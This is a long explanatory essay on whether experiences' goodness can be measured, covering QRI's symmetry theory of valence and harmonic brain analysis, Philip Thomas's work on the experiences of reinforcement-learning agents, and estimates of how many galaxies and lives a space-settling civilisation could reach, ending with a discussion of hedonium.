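A doctor who asks two patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 can't tell whether one patient's 9 is worse than the other's 4. The patients may use the scale differently, and nobody can feel both pains and check. This matters little in a clinic, because the doctor mainly needs to know whether each patient is improving. But a civilisation choosing which minds to create would have to compare experiences in minds that don't exist yet, some of them quite unlike a human's.

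Adding up experiences requires knowing how much better or worse one is than another, so ranking them from worst to best would not be enough either. Anyone who accepts the total view also needs a true zero, the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad, to know whether an extra life raises or lowers the total. QRI's writers think there is a fact about how good or bad each experience is, and that with a mature science, we could work it out from the physical state of a brain.

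### QRI's seven assumptions

*The Universal Plot* rests on seven assumptions. Gómez-Emilsson thinks they support one another and only make sense together, but they serve different purposes, and the project of optimising the universe could go ahead without several of them.

| Assumption | What it adds | Could the project drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness realism | An experience is as real and definite as the mass of an electron | No, if valence is to be a fact that people can discover |
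| Qualia formalism | Consciousness is quantitative in principle | In part: valence needs numbers, but colours and smells may not |
| Valence structuralism | How good an experience feels depends on its structure | Yes, if reports or behaviour give another route to valence |
| The pleasure principle | Expected good and bad feelings drive behaviour, even when people think otherwise | Yes |
| Physicalism | The equations of physics fully describe what causes what, consciousness included | Yes, if reliable laws still link physical states to experiences |
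| Open individualism | Everyone is, in some sense, one consciousness | Yes |
| Universal Darwinism | Natural selection works at every level, possibly even among universes | Yes for measurement, but it bears on whether good values last |

The pleasure principle is a claim about what motivates people. On this account, people like how they feel while eating ice cream but mistakenly think the ice cream itself is great. Gómez-Emilsson calls this mistake the tyranny of the intentional object. If he is right, the objective list view loses some support, because people may value knowledge and friendship only for the feelings that come with them. But hedonism doesn't depend on the principle, because a hedonist can accept that a person wants friends for their own sake and still think that person is wrong about what makes a life go well.

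Open individualism is the easiest to give up. Gómez-Emilsson himself writes that its truth matters less here than the fact that people can experience it as true, because the experience might make them more willing to cooperate.

The Qualia Research Institute's own statement of its theory of valence, *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, has a shorter list of assumptions: consciousness realism, physicalism, qualia formalism and qualia structuralism (the claim that the mathematical description of an experience has regularity and structure). The list includes nothing about motivation, personal identity or evolution, so a reader who finds open individualism absurd can still take the measurement theory seriously.

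### From mathematical objects to symmetry

Qualia formalism is the claim that for every moment of experience there is a mathematical object that describes it exactly. As a rough illustration, people judge orange similar to red, yellow similar to orange, and so on through green, blue and purple back to red, so a circle represents the similarities between hues well. A full description would do the same for everything in an experience at once. Michael Johnson, the QRI co-founder who developed the theory, took the goal of finding such an object from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's attempt to derive one from the way the parts of a system affect one another. Johnson thought Tononi's details might be wrong but the goal was correct.

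Closer to Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* summarises valence realism as the view that how good an experience feels is a real and well-defined property of conscious states. If a mathematical object captures everything about an experience, it must capture this property too. This implies valence structuralism, the view that two experiences with the same structure feel equally good, whatever caused them and whoever has them.

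In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Johnson proposed the symmetry theory of valence, which holds that the more symmetrical the object that describes an experience, the better the experience feels. A symmetry is a change that leaves a thing exactly as it was. A square has eight, counting rotations, reflections and doing nothing, while an oblong has four.

The case for looking at global structure starts from everyday observations. A catchy song and a hard problem may each be enjoyable alone but unpleasant together. Lying on a beach is no fun for someone who is restless. Some meditators learn to make a pain hurt less without changing its location or other qualities. Qualia Research Institute compares consciousness to a painting whose pleasantness belongs to the whole canvas, since the same patch of colour can improve one painting and spoil another. These observations fit the idea that valence depends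 on how the parts of an experience combine, but that idea is compatible with many other theories, and none of the examples favours symmetry in particular.

QRI intends the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system, not just human brains. Let S be the space of all possible moments of experience. A function C maps a recording of a brain's activity to a point in S, and an interpreter function I extracts properties from that point. According to the theory, the valence given by I corresponds to the symmetry of the point. Nobody has either function yet. To find them, researchers would have to know which physical process produces consciousness and where one mind stops and the next begins.

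A further difficulty with S is that the same information can take many mathematical forms, some more symmetrical than others. The ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 has four symmetries. If we measure x in units twice as long, writing u = x/2, the equation becomes u² + y² = 1, a circle, which has infinitely many symmetries. The change of units loses no information, but it changes the amount of symmetry. A critic can therefore ask whether the symmetry is a property of the experience or of the notation.

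QRI accepts that the theory would be meaningless if the choice of S were arbitrary, and gives two answers. First, researchers could prefer whichever object requires the shortest transformation from the physical data. Second, Johnson expects the problem to disappear eventually, because once scientists know the right substrate and its boundaries, the physical description may itself be the object. QRI adds that plausible candidates probably won't differ dramatically in symmetry. The ellipse is a reason to doubt this, since rescaling one axis is a very short transformation, yet it can produce a circle, which is much more symmetric. Johnson's answer is stronger, but it postpones the definition until someone has solved much of the problem of consciousness.

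### Scoring the brain's harmonics

Without the true mathematical object, QRI needed a stand-in that existing scanners could measure. The neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who did not work for QRI, had developed a suitable technique called connectome-specific harmonic waves. In 2017 Gómez-Emilsson combined it with Johnson's theory to produce a method with four steps.

1. Researchers map the connectome, the network of connections between brain regions. Like a guitar string, the network has natural patterns of vibration, or harmonics, which range from broad waves across the whole brain to very fine ones. Mathematically, these are the eigenvectors ψ<sub>k</sub> of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that compares the activity of each region with that of its neighbours.
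2. They record brain activity with functional MRI and write each snapshot as a weighted sum of harmonics, x(t) = Σ a<sub>k</sub>(t)ψ<sub>k</sub>. The weights show how strongly each harmonic is present, much as a trained ear can tell which piano keys produced a chord.
3. They compare the harmonics in pairs and score each pair for consonance and dissonance, giving more weight to stronger harmonics. A hundred harmonics make 4,950 pairs.
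4. They add up the scores and estimate how much of the activity is noise. The totals form what QRI calls a Consonance Dissonance Noise Signature.

The prediction is that a brain with more consonance feels better and a brain with more dissonance feels worse.

A toy rule for musical notes, much simpler than anything a laboratory would use, can illustrate the scoring. If two notes have frequencies in the ratio p:q in lowest terms, their consonance is 1/(pq). If they are closer together than 6:5, a minor third, the pair also gets a dissonance of 1. The rule multiplies both scores by the power of the two notes, and valence is total consonance minus total dissonance.

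Suppose a chord has notes at 200, 300 and 400 Hz, each with a power of 1. The pairs have ratios of 3:2, 4:3 and 2:1, so their consonance is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/2 = 0.75. No pair is dissonant, so the chord scores 0.75. If the middle note moves up to 375 Hz, the ratios become 15:8, 16:15 and 2:1, and consonance falls to about 0.51. The notes at 375 and 400 Hz also clash, which subtracts 1, so the chord scores −0.49. If the middle note is played at a tenth of the power, the clash subtracts only 0.1 and the score rises to 0.40.

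The example also shows why QRI treats consonance as a kind of symmetry. The first chord's sound wave repeats every hundredth of a second, so shifting it by that amount leaves it unchanged. The second chord's wave repeats only every twenty-fifth of a second, so fewer shifts leave it unchanged.

However, the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. If a clash lowered the score by 0.1 instead of 1, the second chord would score 0.41 and count as pleasant. Researchers who could adjust the rule after seeing the data could fit almost any result, so a fair test requires fixing the rule beforehand.

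### Evidence and objections

The most familiar evidence is that people like musical harmony and symmetrical faces and buildings. This fits the theory but hardly tests it. For example, evolution could have given people a taste for symmetrical faces because symmetry is a sign of health. QRI also assumes that a symmetrical input produces a symmetrical experience, and nobody can check that without the function C.

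A direct test would put people in a scanner, have them do things that make them feel miserable or peaceful, and check whether the signature changes as predicted. A critic from neuroscience proposed this to Johnson in 2021 and asked several times for such evidence, but Johnson did not provide any. By then QRI could carry out the full harmonic analysis itself and had formed partnerships with King's College London, Imperial College London and the Czech Republic's National Institute of Mental Health. It had the means to run a test, but it was still presenting the theory with far more confidence than its data justified.

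Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. Qualia Research Institute's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* describes emotions mainly by their valence and their arousal, which is how energised a person feels, and misery and peace differ in both. A drug that produces bliss may also change arousal, attention and the sense of self, so an unusual brain rhythm during a blissful trip could reflect any of those changes rather than the bliss. The most informative studies would compare states that are equally intense but differ in valence, such as ecstasy and panic, and test whether consonance predicts people's ratings better than simpler measures of brain activity.

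A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Johnson acknowledges that harmonic analysis depends on a chain of inferences about scanners and brain anatomy, and that applying it to consciousness requires more. If the signature failed to track people's feelings, QRI could attribute the failure to the stand-in and still maintain that the law is true.

Some objections concern the mechanism. Johnson has suggested that the brain reduces dissonance among its harmonics much as it reduces errors in its predictions, and that dissonant systems tend to shake themselves apart. The neuroscientific critic replied that a brain has an obvious reason to predict its surroundings correctly but no clear reason to keep its rhythms in harmony, and that neural networks do not destroy themselves when they are out of sync. Another reader asked why symmetry should explain a feeling any better than the firing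 of neurons in areas involved in attraction and repulsion. A defender could answer that fundamental laws never explain why they hold, but defenders of any rival law could say the same, so the experimental evidence matters more.

Boredom is an awkward case for the predicted link between order in the world and good feelings. A blank wall is very orderly, but few people enjoy staring at one. Johnson suggests that boredom evolved to stop animals from getting stuck in easy pleasures, and that an unusually low rate of prediction errors may trigger it. This could be true, but it also means that a pleasant pattern need not stay pleasant, which weakens the link.

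Johnson thinks evolution has kept people's reports roughly in line with their experiences, but only where accurate reporting was useful. In a mind with a different history, behaviour might not reflect valence. If so, researchers could calibrate a measure against the reports of humans in ordinary states, but would have no independent way to check it on the unusual states and artificial minds for which a civilisation would need it most.

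*A review of Principia Qualia* makes the related point that without a broader theory of consciousness, we learn little from testing correlations in isolation. That seems too strong as a general rule. People built useful thermometers long before they understood heat, and a valence meter that worked on humans would be valuable in medicine even if nobody knew why it worked. But calibrating a thermometer on water doesn't show how to measure the temperature inside a star. The review's objection does apply to the cosmic project, which depends on extending the measure far beyond the cases anyone could check.

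In reply, Johnson says that correct answers to old mysteries often look strange at first. He also allows that the theory might be wrong about experience but right that the brain works by reducing dissonance among its harmonics. He judges progress partly by how useful the framework proves to groups developing technology for emotional wellbeing, and QRI has been in contact with such groups. Another defender, who read the review, argued that symmetry is a promising way to link physics to psychology because it appears at many scales. Johnson has since left the institute, according to QRI Wiki, and restated the theory in a 2023 paper. The same reader thought the paper proposed better tests but had narrower ambitions.

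Gómez-Emilsson gives a more personal defence in Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021). He recalls starting out very sceptical and changing his mind over about three years, partly through meditation and other intense states. He thinks that very few people outside QRI really understand the theory, and that it becomes an obvious fit for those who share enough of its assumptions and have had a wide enough range of experiences. Unusual experiences can be a good source of hypotheses, but they are a poor way to settle a dispute, because a sceptic who hasn't had them has nothing to examine and one who has may describe them differently.

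### How theories of consciousness change what is measured

Suppose engineers copy a happy person's brain into software, and the copy behaves exactly as the person would. Whether the copy is happy depends on what consciousness is. Gómez-Emilsson writes v(s|i) for the valence of a system s when it receives an input i. He then sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which they locate consciousness.

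A behaviourist holds that only the relation between inputs and outputs matters, so the copy has the same valence as the person because it responds in the same way. Valence would then be easy to measure, since this needs no access to the inside of the system, but Gómez-Emilsson can't see how anyone would write an equation that derives suffering from outward behaviour. Behaviourism also implies that a giant table of prepared answers is happy if it gives the right replies.

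A functionalist looks at how a system gets from input to output. This requires finding a function A(s) that lists the algorithms the system is running, then determining which of them feel good or bad. On this view, the copy is probably happy, since it runs the same algorithms, while the table of answers probably isn't. But A(s) may have no unique value, because which algorithm a physical object is running may depend on how an observer chooses to interpret it.

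Functionalists also disagree about which role makes a state painful. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which searches language models for internal representations of pain, lists several accounts from philosophy. Pain might represent a disturbance in the body, represent that disturbance as bad for the subject, or amount to a command to protect the injured part. On another account, a state is pain because of how it feels. The paper tests for pain by functional criteria, so its results would be most convincing to people who already think function is what matters.

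QRI prefers a version of physicalism in which experience is the intrinsic nature of physical stuff and physics describes how that stuff behaves. On this view, the measurement starts from Ph(s), the best available account of what the system physically is. A software copy of a brain runs on chips whose physical activity is nothing like a brain's, so it could have very different experiences from the original, or none. Johnson expects a learning program on a conventional computer to have only slight, fragmentary experiences. If a civilisation is deciding whether to fill star systems with digital people, almost all the value at stake could depend on whether this view is right.

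The standard objection to this kind of physicalism is that if two systems run the same algorithms and only one is conscious, consciousness seems to have no function, and it would be luck that brains are made of the right material. Gómez-Emilsson replies that unified experiences may help a brain compute, in which case evolution could have favoured them. His example is David Pearce's proposal that quantum coherence, a fragile state in which particles behave as one system, binds the contents of an experience together. Gómez-Emilsson concedes that the brain looks far too warm for this and that the theory seems "exceedingly unlikely", but he values it because experiments could refute its predictions.

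Finally, there may be no fact to measure. Some functionalists accept that there is no uniquely correct answer to which algorithm a system runs, and conclude that consciousness is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of how people sort things. Asking exactly how much a system suffers would then be like asking how many mountains there are in Scotland. People could agree on a definition and count, but two societies with different definitions could reach different answers without either being mistaken. The project could continue with an agreed definition, but it would be promoting a standard that somebody chose, as it would if moral anti-realism were true, and no discovery about the brain would show that the standard was right.

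### Valence in learning agents

In *Qualia Optimization*, the computer scientist Philip Thomas (2025) assumes that artificial agents have experiences and asks how to improve those experiences without making the agents worse at their jobs. He starts from functionalism, with the working assumption that if a process in an agent plays the same role as a process behind some human experience, the two feel similar. He chooses this starting point because rivals such as panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic property of matter, give little guidance about which processes would feel good.

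The agents learn by reinforcement, which means they act, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to get more. Thomas scores each design on performance, p, and on the quality of the agent's experience, q. A designer might maximise a weighted average, λq + (1 − λ)p, or maximise p while keeping q above some minimum. In the motivating example, a rat must learn to change compartments when a light comes on. An experimenter can teach it with electric shocks or with food, and the rat may learn the same behaviour either way, but presumably enjoys the food more.

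Thomas shows that the obvious definition of q, the total reward the agent receives, fails. If the designer adds a bonus c to every reward and the agent subtracts c before using it, the agent learns and behaves exactly as before, but its q rises by c·n/(1 − γ), where n is the number of episodes and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With c = 10, n = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, q goes up by 100,000. q can also change without any change to the machine, because the same bits can stand for the reward or for the reward plus c, depending only on how an observer reads them. Thomas's slides on *Qualia Optimization* give the example of eight bits that represent 164, −36 or 37 under three different conventions. Under this definition of q, a machine's happiness would depend on which convention an observer chose for reading its memory.

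Thomas calls such definitions representation-exploitable and looks for representation-robust ones, meaning that relabelling leaves q unchanged. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is, meets this condition because it stays the same when someone renames the values of a discrete variable. Robustness rules out bad measures but doesn't identify a good one, since an agent whose q was the entropy of its perceptions would be happiest watching television static.

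The ellipse raises the same problem for QRI, since changing the coordinates creates symmetry just as changing the encoding creates reward. Thomas mentions a solution close to QRI's, which is to suppose that one representation is correct by nature and ignore the rest. A physicalist can accept this more easily than a functionalist who thinks that only the computation matters.

Thomas next considers surprise. Many learning agents compute a prediction error, δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s), where r is the latest reward, v(s) is how much future reward the agent expected before acting, and v(s′) is how much it expects afterwards. A positive error means things are going better than expected. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) had already identified happiness with this quantity, though it called its theory very preliminary. The idea has some biological appeal because dopamine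 neurons in primates seem to signal the same kind of error.

This definition is also exploitable. If the agent lowers all its expectations by 5 and γ is 0.9, every error rises by 0.5, so a permanently pessimistic agent would count as happier. The biology is also less helpful than it first appears, because neuroscientists now link dopamine more to wanting than to liking. An addict, for example, can crave a drug but take little pleasure in it. In one small region of the brain, stimulating opioid receptors doubled animals' signs of enjoying sugar, while stimulating dopamine made them want to eat more with no sign of greater enjoyment.

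Thomas's preferred candidate looks at behaviour instead of an internal signal. It measures how much more likely the agent becomes to repeat what it just did:

L = (probability of the action after learning) / (probability of the action before learning).

If an action's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, L is 1.2. Renaming the actions or re-encoding the memory does not alter these probabilities, so L stays the same. The measure also suggests training agents differently, by strengthening good actions a lot and bad actions a little, and never weakening any action.

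Suppose an agent has two actions, and learning adds 0.04 to the probability of the good one each time the agent tries it and 0.01 to the probability of the bad one each time the agent tries that. If the agent tries each half the time, the probability of the good action rises by 0.015 on average, so the agent improves. If it tries the good action only a tenth of the time, that probability falls by 0.005 on average, so the agent gets worse. The method therefore needs careful tuning. Derek Lacy, an undergraduate working with Thomas, added a bias of this kind to two standard algorithms, and Thomas reports that this sometimes reduced performance only slightly.

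It may not make an agent feel better, however. If dopamine drives reinforcement without pleasure, a reinforced action need not be pleasant, and Thomas defends the measure only as a reasonable stand-in. He also found no general definition of reinforcement. An agent's memory may mix its habits with its beliefs about the current situation, in which case nobody can tell whether the agent would now act differently in a similar situation or merely thinks the situation has changed. According to the slides, the work ends without a satisfying formalisation.

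Thomas's first model failed in a way that matters for any attempt to add up value across a civilisation. It allowed designers to place an interface between the agent and the world, for example to swap shocks for food. Thomas noticed that designers could always get a perfect score by putting the agent that does the work inside the interface, where its feelings don't count, and attaching a second agent that lives in bliss and does nothing useful. The system performs excellently and only the second agent's experience is counted, so the score is perfect even if the worker is miserable. Thomas responded by removing the interface, and suggests that future work might assess the experience of a whole system instead of one agent within it.

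QRI also lists how to draw the boundary of a mind among the problems to solve before the symmetry theory has a precise meaning. If a data centre runs a million closely linked copies of a happy program, it may contain a million happy minds, one large mind, or none. On the total view, the data centre could be a million times as valuable in the first case as in the second, even if every instrument gave the same reading of how good the experience was.

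## Estimating the resources within reach

Even a civilisation that travelled at almost the speed of light and lasted forever could reach only a finite number of galaxies, because space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, but the distances between such groups are growing. According to the standard model of cosmology, this expansion is accelerating because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the long run, the distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years.

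To see why this sets a limit, imagine a grid that stretches with space, so that galaxies stay in place on it and each unit is one light year long today. As the grid stretches, light takes longer to cross each unit. If distances doubled every 12 billion years starting now, light would cross 8.7 billion units during the first doubling, with the number halving in each later doubling. The total would never exceed about 17 billion units, however long the light travelled. Space is expanding slightly faster now than it will in the long run, so the actual limit is a little lower. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates it as 16.5 billion light years and calls the region inside it the affectable universe.

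The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, but less than 5% of its galaxies are still within reach. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary of this reachable region where Ord does. The galaxies now crossing it have a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how much expansion has stretched their light.

Ord uses the density of galaxies to calculate that the affectable universe contains about 17.5 billion of them, which he rounds to 20 billion. They hold between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. His estimate supports the figure of 20 billion in the argument that linear views are hard to satisfy, but only for travel at close to the speed of light. A ship that keeps up a tenth of that speed covers a tenth of the distance, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. A ship from Earth travelling below about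 0.2% of light speed may not escape the Milky Way.

The limit also depends on the nature of dark energy. In the standard model, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w, is exactly −1, and Ord reported in 2021 that measured values were within about 10% of that. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is finite. If w is above −1/3, the limit disappears, although most matter might decay before anyone arrived. If w is below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilisation might have much less time than Ord's estimates suggest.

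### From stars to lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could support. He took the supercluster, a small part of the affectable universe, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.

1. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second.
2. A human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer, so one star could run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds.
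3. All the stars together could run 10<sup>38</sup> minds. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> lives.
4. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives.

Bostrom assumed ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster could then support 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion lives.

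The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, enough to supply 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds with 38 watts each, almost twice what a human brain uses. It is less certain that these minds would feel anything. If QRI's physicalism is right, only Bostrom's estimate for biological minds may count.

Newberry (2021) makes similar estimates for several regions in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a working draft from the Global Priorities Institute. Newberry assumes that Earth can support 11 billion people and that space habitats could use all of a star's light equally well. For digital people, Newberry assumes that 1% of the available light goes to minds that need 20 watts each.

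| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> |
| Affectable universe | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |

The last two biological figures differ from Newberry's 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>35</sup> because of an arithmetical slip in the draft. Its method, multiplying 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people per star by 10<sup>11</sup> stars and then by about 4 billion galaxies, produces the higher figures used here. These are also closer to the estimates of Anders Sandberg, who is writing a book, *Grand Futures*, about what physics would allow a civilisation to achieve. His outline, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, gives populations of at least 10<sup>29</sup> for the Milky Way and 10<sup>38</sup> across many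 galaxies.

Newberry's figure is about two billion times higher than Bostrom's ten billion people per star, mainly because Bostrom's amounts to one Earth per star. A difference this large would make most estimates useless, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the numbers being huge.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concluded that, on the total view, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these figures seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. A delay of that length wastes a tiny fraction of the resources, whereas extinction wastes all of them.

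Suppose that humanity has a probability p of surviving to settle space, that the resources last T years, and that a delay uses up d of those years. The expected value is then proportional to p(T − d). A safety measure that raises p by Δ is worth the delay as long as d is less than

TΔ/(p + Δ).

If T is a billion years and the measure raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the limit is almost 20 million. This is why Bostrom says reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. On his biological estimate, a year of delay loses 10<sup>21</sup> lives and a billion years of settlement contains 10<sup>30</sup>. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point therefore adds 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives, ten million times the loss from a year's delay.

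Ord reaches a similar result by counting the galaxies that move out of reach. About three are lost every year, or one in 5 billion. The loss would be about 0.02% after a million years, 1% after 50 million and about 20% after a billion. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. By this measure, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by more than about two parts in a billion.

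The comparison is most sensitive to T. A civilisation that survived its present dangers might expect to last only 100,000 years, in which case one percentage point would justify a delay of between 1,000 and 2,000 years. That is still much longer than any delay people could realistically cause. Ord also sees reason to expect a longer future once settlement begins, because independent settlements are unlikely to perish in the same disaster.

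Bostrom allows that the case for favouring safety over speed is weaker for people who think we have obligations only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. If some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, faster progress might save them from dying of old age. Someone with this view would have to balance speed against safety.

### How settlement could work

Using much of this energy would mean leaving Earth. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg points out that if humanity used a hundred times as much energy as it does now, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree. Forethought thinks humanity will probably settle other star systems if it survives, and that this could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth.

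*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan. The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and make more solar collectors. The new collectors go into orbit around the Sun and beam energy back for more mining. Even if it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, exponential growth lets the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

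The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume this machine weighs 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The probe needs a rocket only to slow down. On arrival, the machine lands on an asteroid or planet, makes copies, builds another swarm and fires probes at the galaxy's other stars.

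| Rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies targeted | Probes | Energy (joules) | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.3 hours |

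Even at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reaches far fewer than 20 billion galaxies. They count only bright galaxies, and their probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows the probes relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord's ships instead keep up their speed by stopping and accelerating again.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the most vulnerable. A fission probe must weigh about a million times as much at launch as the machine it delivers. If its engine converted only half as much of the fuel into energy, the launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to about 9,500 under the rocket equation. The swarm could supply the extra energy in less than a week, so the plan would still be feasible.

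Dust is a more serious problem for the fastest probes, because even a tiny grain could destroy one. On the plan's estimate of dust density, about 31 probes must be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to 31<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10<sup>15</sup> probes per galaxy. Slower probes or better shielding might help, but the machines would still have to work after billions of years in space. Ord's shorter trips last only millions of years each, which is easier but still far beyond anything engineers have tested.

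### How much of the endowment is usable

Reaching a galaxy doesn't guarantee that anyone can use what is in it. About 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. But starlight is only a small part of the energy in ordinary matter. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could capture that energy, estimates based on starlight would be far too low. The light that escapes before settlers arrive would also be a minor loss, so delay would matter even less.

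Physics also limits computation, because erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic conclude that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would gather its resources and then wait, gaining a factor of up to 10<sup>30</sup>. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned this strategy, and Ord warns that reliable hardware may be impossible at such temperatures. It is safer to treat the gain as an upper limit than to include it in an estimate of future lives.

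### Other civilisations

The endowment would also be smaller if other civilisations had already claimed part of it. Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that many probably have. If a planet must pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of completing them within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early.

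Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and stop new ones from arising, so only early civilisations see an empty sky. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Humanity's share would then be at most about a 700th of Ord's 20 billion.

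We also lose more by delaying if we have rivals. Suppose that neighbours on all sides are expanding as fast as we would, and that we would meet them in t years if we set out now. Ignoring the expansion of space, a delay of d years reduces the radius of our region by a fraction d/(2t), and its volume by about 3d/(2t). We would lose 1% of the volume by delaying 1.3 million years if t is 200 million years, or 13 million years if t is 2 billion. Safety still matters more than speed, but by a smaller margin than in an empty universe.

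This model depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being suitable for advanced life. If they aren't, humanity may not be early, and there is much less need to invoke rival civilisations to explain why we appeared when we did. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) also finds a substantial probability that we are alone, even in the observable universe, when estimates properly account for scientific uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that a galaxy like ours is equally likely to contain a million civilisations or just one. The average is about half a million, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

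*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without giving off much detectable energy. If so, seeing no expanding alien civilisation is only weak evidence that none exists. Even a conspicuous civilisation could be hard to notice in time, because if it expanded at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion.

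Moral views may limit the usable share even if nobody else is there. Ord suggests that a civilisation that found simple life throughout the universe might stop settling and look after that life instead. Forethought notes that on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe whoever owned them, and the only good outcome might be keeping most of the accessible universe as a nature reserve. Someone with this view could accept Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies and still want humanity to leave almost all of them alone.

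## Deciding what to create with them

A civilisation that used its galaxies would have to choose what to turn them into. Writers have proposed four main options: matter that does nothing except feel wonderful, people whose moods vary but never fall below neutral, a wide variety of civilisations, and digital minds that get much more wellbeing out of each unit of energy than humans can. A civilisation could mix these options, but on some theories any mixture would waste much of the available value.

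### Hedonium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most positive experience per unit of resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, pictured it as very efficient computer hardware running conscious programs with only the features that maximise pleasure. He used the term "dolorium" for hardware that instead produces as much pain as possible.

On a linear view, the ideal future repeats the most efficient arrangement everywhere, and for a hedonist that arrangement is hedonium. If r<sub>i</sub> units of resources go to arrangement i, which yields h<sub>i</sub> units of pleasure per unit of resources, total pleasure is r<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + …, and moving resources to the arrangement with the highest yield always raises the total. This argument assumes that the billionth copy of an experience is worth as much as the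 first, and that an arrangement's yield doesn't depend on what surrounds it. Critics of hedonium who accept hedonism usually reject one of these assumptions.

Shulman argued that hedonistic utilitarians could ignore almost everything except hedonium and dolorium when they estimate the value of settling the galaxy. Animal life uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy and didn't evolve to maximise feeling. The net value would be roughly the amount of hedonium times H, the pleasure it yields per joule, minus the amount of dolorium times D, the pain it yields per joule.

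Shulman assumes by default that H equals D, since connecting a feeling to memory, reflection and decision-making should take about as much hardware for pain as for pleasure. A mind designed for maximum pleasure would not be subject to the evolutionary pressure that can make pain seem stronger, which is that an animal loses far more offspring to a fatal injury than it gains from one mating. If H equals D, three units of hedonium and one of dolorium have a net value of 2H, whereas they would be worth −7H if D were ten times H. He therefore concluded from equal efficiency that even quite weak benevolence could make the future good by a hedonist's standards.

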